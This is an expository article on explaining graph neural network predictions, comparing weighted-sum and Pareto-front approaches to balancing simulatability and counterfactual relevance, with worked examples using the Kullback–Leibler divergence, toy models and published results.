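# Weighted sums and Pareto fronts for balancing simulatability and counterfactual relevance in explanations

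## What do simulatability and counterfactual relevance measure, and why do they conflict?

An explanation of a machine-learning prediction is usually a small part of the model's input that a researcher or an automatic method offers as the reason for the output. Two of the ways to judge an explanation are simulatability, which is how well the explanation alone reproduces the prediction, and counterfactual relevance, which is how much the prediction changes when someone removes part of the explanation. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021) argued against combining the two in a weighted sum, because the weight is hard to set and people reject explanations that are weak on either measure. They searched instead for Pareto-optimal explanations, meaning those for which no other explanation is at least as good on both measures and better on at least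 one. Their proposal is for graph neural networks, and the case for it depends on how the two measures behave in those models.

### Graph neural networks and explanation subgraphs

A graph consists of nodes linked in pairs by edges. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the edges are citations. A graph neural network (GNN) is a model that predicts labels for nodes or graphs by passing information along edges. Predicting labels for single nodes is called node classification. Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers in seven classes, is a common test case. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (2016), Thomas Kipf and Max Welling trained a GNN to predict each Cora paper's class from the words in the papers and the citations between them. Liu and colleagues use Cora in the same way, with a paper's research area as the class.

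In each layer of the model, a node receives a message from every neighbour, the model combines the messages by a sum, an average or a maximum, and a learned function turns the result into the node's new representation. One layer brings in information from the papers directly linked to a given paper, and a second layer adds information from the neighbours of those papers. *A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this process with interactive diagrams. The model turns the last layer's output into class probabilities, for instance 0.9 for databases and 0.1 for another field.

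Liu and colleagues explain a two-layer GNN, so nothing more than two links away from a paper can affect its prediction. Two links can still reach far more papers than a person can take in, so they use an explanation subgraph, G, which is a small part of the input graph containing the target node (the paper whose prediction is being explained). G must be connected, have no cycles, and contain at most C nodes, with C set to 4 in their main experiments. A cycle would allow circular reasons, such as that Alice works on databases because she cites Bob, who works on databases because he cites Alice.

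### Simulatability

For Liu and colleagues, simulatability has two parts. One is simplicity, which the limit of C nodes enforces. The other is faithfulness, and they measure it by running the GNN twice, once on the full graph and once on G alone, and comparing the two lists of probabilities for the target node. Call the first list y and the second y′. Then

ν(G) = −[KL(y‖y′) + KL(y′‖y)].

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions p and q, KL(p‖q) is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all classes. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. Because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are generally different, the formula adds both. The minus sign makes higher values of ν better, so ν is 0 for a perfect match and negative otherwise.

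Suppose there are two fields, and the model's prediction on the full graph is (0.9, 0.1). On a certain subgraph G it is (0.8, 0.2). The two divergences are

- KL(y‖y′) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037
- KL(y′‖y) = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.044

and so ν(G) ≈ −0.081. For a sense of scale, a subgraph that reversed the prediction to (0.1, 0.9) would have a ν of about −3.52.

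"Simulatability" more often means that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. Hase and Bansal (2020) use the word this way in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, and they test it by having people make such predictions. Calculating ν involves no people. It compares the model's output on more input with its output on less, and most researchers would call the result faithfulness or sufficiency. The two notions can differ greatly. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of the full list of a model's weights, which determines the model's output perfectly even though nobody can predict the output by reading it.

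The limit of four nodes rules out anything that unwieldy. But a reader who looks at four papers and their links still has to guess what the GNN computes from them, and ν does not measure how good that guess would be. Its advantage as a proxy for human simulatability is that a computer can evaluate it for thousands of subgraphs. Language models are another imperfect proxy. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers. On several datasets, the language models agreed with the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time without an explanation, apparently because they solved the classification task themselves.

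### Counterfactual relevance

To find out what a part of G contributes, one can take it out and run the model again. What remains is the counterfactual subgraph, G̃, which must still contain the target node. Liu and colleagues define

μ(G, G̃) = [ν(G) − ν(G̃)] / (number of elements removed)

and take the absolute value, |μ|, as the counterfactual relevance. Since G has no cycles, every node that goes takes exactly one edge with it as long as G̃ stays connected, and it then makes no difference whether one counts nodes or edges.

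In the example, suppose removing one node makes the prediction fall to (0.5, 0.5). The same formula gives ν(G̃) ≈ −0.879, and |μ| is 0.879 − 0.081, or about 0.80. If the same fall required removing two nodes, |μ| would be about 0.40. The division favours small removals with large effects, which are more informative about where the prediction comes from.

Because of the absolute value, a node that worsens the match can count as much as one that improves it. If the example is reversed, so that G gives (0.5, 0.5) and removing one node improves the prediction to (0.8, 0.2), μ is −0.80 and |μ| is again 0.80. Liu and colleagues interpret a large |μ| as a sign that the removed part probably caused the prediction *on G*, and that interpretation holds in both cases. But in the reversed case, the node is not a reason for the prediction on the full graph, which is the one that needed explaining. This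 effect is limited because ν(G̃) cannot exceed 0, so a removal that improves the match cannot yield a |μ| larger than |ν(G)|. Only explanations with poor simulatability can therefore gain much counterfactual relevance this way.

A second peculiarity is that |μ| can be zero even when the removal changes the prediction, because μ compares how far the predictions on G and G̃ are from the full-graph prediction rather than comparing them directly with each other. For example, with three fields, the full-graph prediction might be (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If G gives (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and G̃ gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), the removal has moved 0.2 of the probability from the second field to the third. But both predictions are equally far from the full-graph prediction, with a ν of about −0.11 each, so |μ| is exactly zero.

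The wider literature on GNN explanations uses a similar pair of measures, called sufficiency and necessity. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) describes sufficiency as a test that keeps only the explanation, and necessity as a test that removes the explanation from the graph and records how far the output drops. Sufficiency is close to ν. Necessity differs from |μ| because it removes the explanation from the *full* graph, whereas Liu and colleagues remove a part of the *explanation*. For example, a paper may have nine neighbours that all point to the same field. Deleting one of them from the full graph barely changes the output, so its necessity is low. If the explanation contains only the target and that one neighbour, deleting the neighbour may change the output a lot, which makes |μ| high. Results on necessity therefore apply to counterfactual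 relevance only by analogy.

### Why the two conflict

The two measures conflict because of redundancy. *FlowX* (2022), a paper on tracing the flow of messages through a GNN, notes that these models generally use redundant information to make predictions. An explanation that includes several neighbours with the same message comes close to the full-graph prediction, but losing any one of them hardly matters because the others supply the same evidence. An explanation that relies on a single neighbour is highly sensitive to its loss, but may fall short of the full-graph prediction because one neighbour is weaker evidence than many.

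A toy model makes the trade-off visible. Let the target paper have nine neighbours, each with the same score of 2.44 in favour of databases, while the target's own text has a score of 0. The model averages the scores of the target and its neighbours and converts the average into a probability with the logistic function. On the full graph the average is 2.44 × 9/10, or about 2.20, which corresponds to a probability of 0.90. On a subgraph with k of the neighbours it is 2.44 × k/(k + 1). With at most four nodes, an explanation can hold up to three neighbours:

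| Neighbours in G | Probability of databases on G | Simulatability ν | Highest counterfactual relevance of any removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | −0.125 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.84 | −0.037 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.86 | −0.014 | 0.29 |

Every added neighbour improves simulatability and lowers counterfactual relevance. With three neighbours in G, removing one gives a |μ| of only 0.02, because the remaining two still yield a probability of 0.84. The 0.29 in the table comes from removing all three and dividing the effect by three. Liu and colleagues write that dividing by the number of removed elements prohibits extreme counterfactuals that leave only the target node in G. In this toy model, the division only lowers the score of such counterfactuals, and they remain the best choice in every row.

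The two measures tend to conflict, but not for every node. If the target has only one neighbour, and the two together give (0.9, 0.1), then G can contain the whole neighbourhood. This G reproduces the prediction perfectly, and removing the neighbour gives a |μ| of 0.88, so the same explanation is best on both measures. Liu and colleagues accordingly claim only that the two measures *can* conflict.

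How sharply they compete also depends on how a neighbour is removed. The toy model averages over the nodes that remain. One could instead set the absent neighbours' messages to zero and still divide by ten. An explanation with one neighbour would then have a ν of −0.66 instead of −0.125, and a |μ| of 0.22 instead of 0.75. Di Mauro and colleagues show that the two procedures agree for GNNs that sum their messages, but can disagree for the graph convolutional network, which Liu and colleagues explain, because it scales each message by the number of links at its two ends. They ranked edges with each procedure and then scored both rankings with each. In 9 of 11 combinations of dataset and model where the procedures can disagree, each ranking scored better under the procedure that had produced it. Liu and colleagues rerun the model on each subgraph, which corresponds to averaging over the nodes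 that remain.

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from real data that is consistent with the toy model. A GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic, and chemists know that a nitrobenzene structure is responsible. A method that searches only for a sufficient subgraph finds this structure but also includes edges from other carbon rings, because its objective doesn't penalize extra edges. A method that searches only for a necessary subgraph returns just three edges. Removing them breaks the structure and flips the prediction, but they don't show what makes the molecule mutagenic. The paper uses this example to motivate a method that seeks both sufficiency and necessity. The example illustrates the mechanism, but a single case can't show how common it is.

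*GNNX-BENCH* (2023) tests GNN explanation methods that look for subgraphs sufficient to keep the prediction. It removes these subgraphs from the graph and counts how often the predicted class flips. The flip rate is low on Proteins and IMDB-B, which have larger graphs, and higher on datasets with smaller graphs. This pattern is consistent with redundancy, since a larger graph has more left over to support the same prediction. The paper also gives a simpler explanation, which is that these methods were not trained to find parts whose removal flips the prediction.

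The most direct evidence of this conflict comes from Liu and colleagues. On Citeseer, a citation network of about 3,300 papers in six classes, they varied the maximum number of nodes their search could pick (C, up to five) and how far those nodes could be from the target. As both limits rose, simulatability improved and counterfactual relevance fell. The curves levelled off at a distance of two links, as expected for a two-layer model.

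A limit of five nodes still allows every subgraph of four, so raising the limit cannot remove any explanation with high counterfactual relevance. The fall in counterfactual relevance must come from which explanations the method selected once larger ones were available. The experiment shows that the selected explanations traded one quality for the other as they grew, but not that the trade was unavoidable for any particular paper.

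### Weighted sums, dominance and the Pareto front

When two objectives conflict, someone has to decide how to treat explanations that are better on one and worse on the other. The example here uses three candidate explanations for the same prediction. Each candidate pairs an explanation subgraph G with a counterfactual subgraph G̃, because |μ| is undefined until we choose what to remove.

| Candidate | ν | Absolute value of μ | Weighted sum, λ = 0.2 | Weighted sum, λ = 1 |
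|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.25 |
| C | −0.30 | 0.90 | −0.12 | 0.60 |

A reproduces the full-graph prediction almost exactly but reacts little to the removal. C reproduces the prediction poorly but reacts strongly, and B lies between them on both measures.

A weighted sum combines the two objectives into a single score, here ν + λ|μ|, and the candidate with the highest score wins. The weight λ sets how much simulatability one unit of counterfactual relevance is worth. At λ = 0.2, a gain of 0.10 in |μ| makes up for a loss of 0.02 in ν, and A wins. At λ = 1, the same gain makes up for a loss of 0.10, and C wins. The winner changes only because of λ, since the measurements are the same in both columns.

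Dominance compares candidates without using weights. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A has the better ν (−0.02 against −0.10) and B has the better |μ| (0.35 against 0.20). The same is true of B and C, where B has the better ν and C the better |μ|, and of A and C. B would dominate a further candidate with a ν of −0.12 and a |μ| of 0.30, because B is better on both objectives. Someone who values both qualities has no reason to choose that candidate while B is available, whatever exchange rate they think is right.

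A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate dominates it, and the objective values of the Pareto-optimal candidates make up the Pareto front. In the example, the front is the three points (−0.02, 0.20), (−0.10, 0.35) and (−0.30, 0.90). Candidates that share the same G and differ only in what they remove have the same ν, so only the removal with the highest |μ| can be on the front. Liu and colleagues find their candidates by enumerating the small subgraphs around the target node.

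Definition 3 in the 2021 paper mistakenly reverses the dominance relation. Definition 2 writes (G₂, G̃₂) ≺ (G₁, G̃₁) when (G₁, G̃₁) dominates (G₂, G̃₂). Definition 3 then calls (G₁, G̃₁) Pareto-optimal if there is no (G₂, G̃₂) ≺ (G₁, G̃₁), which means that it dominates no other pair. This would exclude B, which dominates the candidate at (−0.12, 0.30), and admit that candidate, which dominates none. Definition 4, which describes the whole set of Pareto-optimal solutions, correctly includes a pair if no other pair dominates it. Definitions 2 and 4 together give the standard concept.

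## Why do many methods use a weighted sum, and why is the weight hard to set?

Dominance eliminates none of A, B and C, so anyone who wants a single explanation still has to choose among them. A weighted sum makes that choice once someone sets λ. Many methods use a weighted sum for practical reasons that have little to do with whether λ is the right exchange rate.

### The practical case for a single score

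Gradient descent needs a single loss. GNNExplainer, a widely used method for explaining GNNs, gives every edge a mask value that sets how much the edge counts. At each step, it calculates how a small change in each value would affect the loss, then shifts all the values to lower it. With two losses, raising an edge's value might lower one loss but increase the other. A weighted sum combines them into a single loss, and the weight sets how much one loss must fall to offset a given rise in the other. This trade-off is the same for every edge.

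A weighted sum also gives one answer from one run. If both weights are positive, the highest-scoring candidate is Pareto-optimal.

Weighted sums are common in research on counterfactual explanations. In this literature, a counterfactual is a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Doyle-Finch and Freitas (2025), in *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation*, give the example of a rejected loan applicant who learns that a salary of £50,000 instead of £35,000 would have secured the loan. Such an explanation should change as little as possible and still describe a realistic applicant, and these goals can conflict. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, wrote that most approaches at the time optimized a weighted sum. *Causality-based Counterfactual Explanation for Classification Models* (2021)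 says the same of most existing studies, and Doyle-Finch and Freitas still call the weighted sum the most common and simplest approach. All three papers propose an alternative, which is some reason to present the weighted sum as the norm. But Navas-Palencia (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling*, uses weighted sums and also describes them as widespread.

Navas-Palencia explains the decisions of scorecards, the points systems that banks use to assess loan applications. The paper aims to find good explanations quickly, so it rules out genetic algorithms that search for the Pareto front because they require too much computation. With at most two changed features, the weighted sum took 0.3 seconds. A method that optimizes the objectives one after another took 0.5 or 0.9 seconds, depending on which objective came first. The paper doesn't report timings for a Pareto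 search, so it doesn't show how long one would take.

Saving computation matters less for the small subgraphs that Liu and colleagues consider, because their algorithm runs the GNN on every candidate anyway. Once ν and |μ| are known, computing ν + λ|μ| for any λ takes one multiplication and one addition per candidate. Their search also doesn't use gradients, so the main remaining advantage of the weighted sum here is that it returns one answer.

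### How CF² turns two conditions into a weighted sum

CF², the method that Tan and colleagues propose for finding sufficient and necessary explanations, shows how weights get into a loss. (The name stands for counterfactual and factual reasoning.) The method starts from a problem without any weights, which is to find the explanation with the fewest edges and features that meets two conditions:

- On the explanation alone, the GNN gives the originally predicted class a higher probability than any other class.
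- On the graph without the explanation, the GNN gives some other class a higher probability than the originally predicted one.

Gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly. An edge is either in the explanation or not, and a condition either holds or fails, so there is no slope to follow. Tan and colleagues therefore allow mask values between 0 and 1, and replace each condition with a penalty for falling short of it. The method then minimizes

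size + λ[αL_f + (1 − α)L_c].

The terms are as follows:

- **Size** is the sum of the mask values over all edges and features. At the end of the search, the method keeps those with a value above 0.5.
- **L_f**, the factual penalty, is max(0, 0.5 + p₂ − p₁). Here p₁ is the probability of the originally predicted class on the explanation alone, and p₂ is the probability of its strongest rival. The penalty is zero once the predicted class leads by at least 0.5.
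- **L_c**, the counterfactual penalty, is max(0, 0.5 + q₁ − q₂), where q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of the same two classes on the graph without the explanation. It is zero once the rival leads by at least 0.5.
- **α** divides the emphasis between the two penalties. A higher α favours sufficiency, and a lower one favours necessity.
- **λ** sets how much extra size the method will accept to reduce the penalties.

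Suppose there are two classes, and a three-edge explanation gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 on its own. The first class leads by 0.6, so L_f is zero. The rest of the graph still gives 0.6 and 0.4, so L_c is 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.7. With λ = 100 and α = 0.6, the loss is 3 + 100 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 31. If adding a fourth edge changes the probabilities from the rest of the graph to 0.5 and 0.5, L_c falls to 0.5 and the loss to 4 + 20 = 24, so the method adds the edge. With λ = 2, adding the edge would raise the loss from 3.56 to 4.4, so the method would leave it out.

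λ is needed because the relaxed problem replaces the conditions with penalties. An explanation that fails a condition is unacceptable in the original problem however small it is, but it can still score best in the relaxed problem if it is small enough, and λ determines how small it has to be.

The λ in ν + λ|μ| corresponds more closely to α in CF² than to CF²'s own λ. In CF², α balances a measure like simulatability against a measure like counterfactual relevance, while λ trades size against strength. The match with α is imperfect because L_c concerns necessity, which differs from |μ|.

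### Objectives on different scales

Tan and colleagues chose λ by bringing the size term and the penalties to the same scale. This gave a λ of 500 for BA-Shapes and Tree-Cycles (two synthetic graphs), 1,000 for Mutag₀ and 20 for NCI1 (two collections of molecules), and 100 for Citeseer. They set α to 0.6 on all five datasets to give sufficiency slightly more weight.

The average molecule has about 32 edges in both molecule datasets, so graph size does not explain the fifty-fold difference in λ. At α = 0.6, the method will accept up to 0.8 extra edges to reduce L_c by 0.1 when λ is 20, and up to 40 when λ is 1,000.

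Matching scales also doesn't determine a single value of λ. Neither penalty can exceed 1.5, so at λ = 20 each weighted penalty is at most 30, which is close to the number of edges in an average NCI1 molecule. At λ = 1,000 each could reach 1,500, so they match the size term on Mutag₀ only if the penalties there are typically far below their maximum. The search itself reduces the penalties, so the matching λ depends on when the terms are compared. Even a perfect match would make the two terms similar in size, but not necessarily equally important to a user.

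Equal weights are not a neutral choice when the two objectives have different units. Navas-Palencia gives a weight of 1 both to the distance between the suggested changes and the applicant's current data and to a measure of how untypical the result would be among real applicants. When the explanation may change two features, the weighted sum selects one with a distance of 1.67 and an untypicality of 7.54. When distance has priority, the selected explanation has a distance of 0.99 and an untypicality of 8.74. The weighted sum selects the first explanation because its untypicality is 1.20 lower and its distance is only 0.68 higher. Raising the weight on distance above 1.20/0.68, or about 1.8, would reverse that ranking.

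Liu and colleagues had a related problem with an alternative method that takes a preference vector, a pair of numbers describing the desired balance between simulatability and counterfactual relevance. They found it hard to use because the two objectives have different ranges, which also vary from one target node to another. They reported only that it did much worse than their own method and left out the results, so readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall came from the ranges.

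The ranges may vary because ν depends on how confident the full-graph prediction is. Reversing a prediction of (0.9, 0.1) gives a ν of −3.52, while reversing one of (0.6, 0.4) gives −0.16, so the first penalty is about 22 times as large.

Recent papers also change their weights from dataset to dataset. *RAW-Explainer* (2025), which deals with GNNs that fill gaps in knowledge graphs, lists the settings for PGExplainer, another GNN explanation method. One weight penalizes large explanations, and another penalizes mask values far from both 0 and 1. On two of the four datasets, the size weight is 2 and the other weight is 4. On the remaining two, the size weight is the larger one, at 5 versus 2 and 4 versus 2.

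Researchers often find these weights by trial. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) adds an explanation loss to GNN training and searches for its weight between 0.0001 and 1, alongside the learning rate and the batch size.

Trial and error works when a separate score shows which setting is best. A learning rate, for example, can be judged by how well the trained model predicts new data. The weight in ν + λ|μ| is harder to set because it is part of the definition of a good explanation. Each value of λ selects the explanation that scores best under that value, and ν and |μ| alone cannot show which value is right. Choosing between values requires an outside standard, such as people's judgements or datasets where the correct explanation is known. Without one, Doyle-Finch and Freitas argue, users have no good reason to prefer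 weights of 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33, and the values that researchers choose are usually largely arbitrary.

### Evidence that the exact weight may matter little

A weight that is hard to justify does less harm if most values lead to similar explanations. The strongest evidence for this comes from Tan and colleagues, who varied α on BA-Shapes and Mutag₀. They report that every value they tried strictly between 0 and 1 gave better explanations than one kind of reasoning alone (α = 0 or α = 1), and conclude that the method is not sensitive to α. On this evidence, including both objectives matters much more than the exact balance between them.

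The form of the penalties probably contributes to this result. Each penalty is zero once the required lead reaches 0.5. When an explanation meets both targets, αL_f + (1 − α)L_c is zero for every α, so the choice of α has no effect. The sum ν + λ|μ| has no such targets. A gain in |μ| adds to the score however high |μ| already is, so λ continues to matter.

The choice of datasets may also contribute. BA-Shapes is a synthetic graph in which house-shaped structures are the correct explanations. For Mutag₀, Tan and colleagues kept only the mutagenic molecules that contain the nitrobenzene structure and the non-mutagenic ones that lack it. In both datasets, a single structure is the right answer to both what is sufficient and what is necessary, so there is less of a trade-off between the two than in a citation network with many redundant neighbours.

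On Mutag₀, all of the explanations that CF² found at α = 0.6 were sufficient and 97 per cent were necessary, so there was hardly any trade-off for α to control. On BA-Shapes, the figures were 68 and 77 per cent. An easy dataset therefore cannot fully explain why changing α made little difference there, and the result is evidence that a rough weight can be good enough.

*SEASONED* (2025), a method for detecting and explaining malicious smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), found a similar plateau. The researchers varied the weight on its counterfactual loss from 0.1 to 1.0, and the scores for sufficiency and necessity were lower below 0.4 and levelled off from there. A second weight gave the most accurate detection between 0.5 and 0.7. A third had to be at least 0.5 to keep the average explanation size below 650. Users of this method don't need precise weights, but they need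 to know roughly where each plateau begins, which the researchers learned by running the tests.

Some weights have less effect than one might expect. *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) shows that the size penalty in GNNExplainer adds the same constant to the gradient of every edge. At any given step, an edge's mask value rises only if the edge improves the prediction loss by more than that constant. A larger weight raises the constant and leaves fewer edges in the explanation, but at that step it doesn't change which edges are the most useful. The exact weight may therefore matter little to someone who only wants the five most important edges. By contrast, the weight between simulatability and counterfactual relevance can change which candidate ranks first.

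### What does λ mean in ν + λ|μ|?

Liu and colleagues don't interpret λ, but an interpretation follows from their definitions. Kullback–Leibler divergence with natural logarithms is measured in nats, so ν is too. Dividing by the number of removed elements puts |μ| in nats per element. Since λ|μ| must be in nats to be added to ν, λ must be a number of elements.

Let d be the number of elements removed. If the removal worsens the match with the full-graph prediction, μ is positive, and substituting its definition into the weighted sum gives

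ν(G) + λ|μ| = (1 + λ/d)ν(G) − (λ/d)ν(G̃).

The score is higher when the explanation matches the full-graph prediction and the remainder does not. The factor λ/d, where d is the number of elements removed, determines how much the remainder counts. When λ equals d, the change caused by the removal counts in full. At λ = 1, the score is 2ν(G) − ν(G̃) if one element is removed, but about 1.33ν(G) − 0.33ν(G̃) if three are removed. A fixed λ therefore gives the remainder less weight as more elements are removed, which may suit a user who prefers small removals.

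The shared units also weaken the objection about varying ranges. Both ν and |μ| are built from the same divergences, so if all the values of ν for a node became ten times smaller, all the values of |μ| would too, and the ranking of candidates would stay the same at every λ. The weight needs to change between nodes only when the relation between the two objectives changes.

The toy model with nine neighbours shows both effects. When the full-graph probability is 0.90, the weighted sum is highest for the explanation with three neighbours if λ is below 0.17, two neighbours if λ is between 0.17 and 0.27, and one neighbour if λ is above 0.27. If every neighbour provides weaker evidence, so that the full-graph probability is only 0.60, ν and |μ| become 13 to 23 times smaller, but the switching points move only to 0.27 and 0.38 because most of the difference in range cancels out. The remaining difference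 still affects the result, since λ = 0.3 selects one neighbour when the probability is 0.90 and two when it is 0.60.

### When a worse explanation gets a higher score

A different problem arises when the removal *improves* the match with the full-graph prediction. Then μ is negative, and the weighted sum becomes

ν(G) + λ|μ| = (1 − λ/d)ν(G) + (λ/d)ν(G̃).

If λ is greater than d, the factor in front of ν(G) is negative. For a fixed G̃, a less faithful explanation then scores higher. Let ν(G̃) = −0.1, d = 1 and λ = 2:

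| ν(G) | Absolute value of μ | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.8 | −0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 0.7 |
| −1.2 | 1.1 | −1.2 + 2 × 1.1 = 1.0 |

The second explanation wins precisely because it reproduces the prediction less well, which leaves the removal more to improve.

Keeping λ at or below 1 prevents this. At least one element is always removed, so d is at least 1 and λ never exceeds it. A worse match then cannot raise the score for a fixed G̃ and d. This gives λ an upper limit, even if its value otherwise seems a matter of taste.

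A Pareto search that uses |μ| has the same fault and has no λ to limit. The second explanation is worse on ν but better on |μ|, so the first does not dominate it, and both can be on the front. The absolute value causes this fault, and using μ with its sign fixes it. The two explanations then have μ values of −0.8 and −1.1, so the first is better on both objectives and dominates the second.

### At what weight does the best method change?

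Liu and colleagues report each method's average ν and average |μ| over all test nodes in each of nine datasets. These averages show how much λ would matter in comparing methods. Their own method, which selects one explanation from the Pareto front, has the best average ν on every dataset, so it would have the highest weighted sum if λ were close to zero. As λ rises, a method with a higher average |μ| eventually overtakes it.

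On Cora, the first to do so is a baseline called Shapley, which selects explanations for their counterfactual relevance. The two methods have the same average score when

−0.049 + 0.467λ = −0.256 + 0.615λ,

which gives λ = 0.207/0.148, or about 1.40. On Amazon-Photo, a network of products that customers often buy together, the first to overtake is a variant of Liu and colleagues' own method. It picks the explanation whose positions in the two rankings are most nearly equal. On Musae-Github, a social network of software developers, it is Shapley again.

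| Dataset | ν, main method | Absolute μ, main method | First to overtake | Its ν | Its absolute μ | λ at which it overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musae-Github | −0.005 | 0.213 | Shapley | −0.030 | 0.247 | 0.74 |
| Cora | −0.049 | 0.467 | Shapley | −0.256 | 0.615 | 1.40 |
| Amazon-Photo | −0.034 | 0.277 | Balanced variant | −0.339 | 0.377 | 3.05 |

These are the lowest and highest of the nine values, with Cora in between, and the other six lie between 1.45 and 2.75. At λ = 2, the main method would rank first on Amazon-Photo but below Shapley on Cora. No single weight in this range would give the same result on every dataset, which supports the claim that λ is hard to set.

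However, the main method has the highest average score on all nine datasets when λ is below about 0.7. If λ is higher but still below 1, to avoid rewarding poor matches, the winner changes on Musae-Github at most. So comparing these methods does not require a precise weight, as long as simulatability has enough weight.

The averages can only illustrate the point. Because a weighted sum is linear, a method's average score equals its average ν plus λ times its average |μ|. But on some nodes, a different method may win at a much lower λ than the averages suggest. The averages also don't show which of a node's own candidates would win, and in the toy model this choice can change at weights as low as 0.17. Finally, none of the methods compared searched for the explanation with the highest weighted sum. A method that did would score at least as well as any of them at every λ, if it chose from the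 same candidates.

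## Which good explanations can no weight return?

With a positive λ, the weighted sum never returns a candidate that another one dominates. But it can miss good candidates, even if we try every value of λ. In the running example, no value selects B, although no other candidate dominates it.

### Why nothing dominates the winner

If λ is positive, no other candidate dominates a candidate X with the highest score, ν + λ|μ|. A candidate that dominated X would be at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. Since both objectives have positive weight, it would score higher than X, which contradicts the choice of X. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, prove the same result for any number of objectives.

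The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the front, so it holds for a finite set of subgraphs, but it does need λ to be above zero. At λ = 0 the score is just ν, so a candidate at (−0.02, 0.10) would tie with A even though A dominates it. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) allows weights of zero, so it claims only that the method finds *weakly* efficient solutions, which are those that no other solution beats on every objective at once.

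### A Pareto-optimal candidate that never wins

Some Pareto-optimal candidates do not win at any λ, and B is one of them. The scores are −0.02 + 0.20λ for A, −0.10 + 0.35λ for B and −0.30 + 0.90λ for C. B beats A only if λ is above 0.08/0.15 (about 0.53) and beats C only if λ is below 0.20/0.55 (about 0.36), so it cannot beat both at the same λ.

| λ | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.005 | −0.030 | A |
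| 0.39 | 0.058 | 0.037 | 0.051 | A |
| 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.060 | A and C tie |
| 0.41 | 0.062 | 0.044 | 0.069 | C |
| 0.60 | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.240 | C |

A scores highest when λ is below 0.4, and C scores highest when λ is above 0.4. At 0.4, A and C both score 0.06, while B scores 0.04. B is therefore an unsupported candidate, meaning one that is Pareto-optimal but that no weight makes the best.

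The table also shows that a small change in λ can move the result from one extreme of the front to the other, since λ = 0.39 returns A and λ = 0.41 returns C. Suppose the GNN gives databases a probability of 0.90 on the full graph, and all three explanations fall short of that, with A giving about 0.85, B about 0.79 and C about 0.69. A user who starts with A and would accept a slightly worse match for more counterfactual relevance may try raising λ a little at a time. They will keep getting A until λ reaches 0.4, and then the probability will drop to 0.69. A rough choice of λ is good enough here only if it is clearly above or below 0.4.

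### Dents in the front

On a plot with |μ| on the horizontal axis and ν on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line with slope −λ. Lines further up and to the right have higher sums. If a line starts far out in that direction and slides back without tilting, the first candidate it touches is the one with the highest sum. Changing λ changes the slope of the line.

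The convex hull of the candidates is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around all of them. A straight line that slides in from outside always touches the band first, so it can never reach a candidate that lies inside. The band runs straight from A to C and passes through ν = −0.08 at |μ| = 0.35. B has a ν of −0.10, so it sits 0.02 below the band, in a dent in the front. Jakob and Blume (2014), in *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum*, illustrate the same problem for a continuous front, where no weight can reach any point in a whole stretch between two points, and call this a serious drawback.

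Raising B's |μ| from 0.35 to 0.45 would remove the dent. B would then lie outside the line from A to C and have the best weighted sum for every λ between 0.32 and 0.44.

When the whole front curves inward, a weighted sum can return only its ends. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2025) gives the example of enclosing as much rectangular ground as possible with as little fence as possible. The Pareto-optimal rectangles are the squares. With equal weights, a square with side x scores half its area minus half its perimeter, or x²/2 − 2x. A side of 2 scores −2, the lowest score of any square. A side of 4 scores 0, a side of 10 scores 30, and the score keeps growing with the side. If the side were limited, the best score would go to either the largest square or one with a side close to zero. Other weights change which square scores lowest, but they never make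 a square between those extremes the best.

### When can weights reach every Pareto-optimal point?

Dents cannot occur in a convex problem. For objectives to be maximized, a problem is convex if any two solutions can be blended in any proportion and the blend scores at least as high on each objective as the weighted average of their scores. If explanations could be blended this way, a blend of 79 per cent A and 21 per cent C would have a ν of at least −0.08 and a |μ| of at least 0.35. It would dominate B, so B would not be Pareto-optimal.

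Williams and Cai state the resulting theorem, as do Resck and colleagues. In a convex problem, every Pareto-optimal solution is a best solution for some set of weights, though a few solutions may need a weight of zero on one objective. For strictly positive weights, Emmerich and Deutz therefore state the theorem only where the trade-off between objectives is bounded, meaning that the gain on one objective cannot be an arbitrarily large multiple of the loss on the other. Trade-offs among finitely many candidates are always bounded, so this exception does not explain why no weight returns B.

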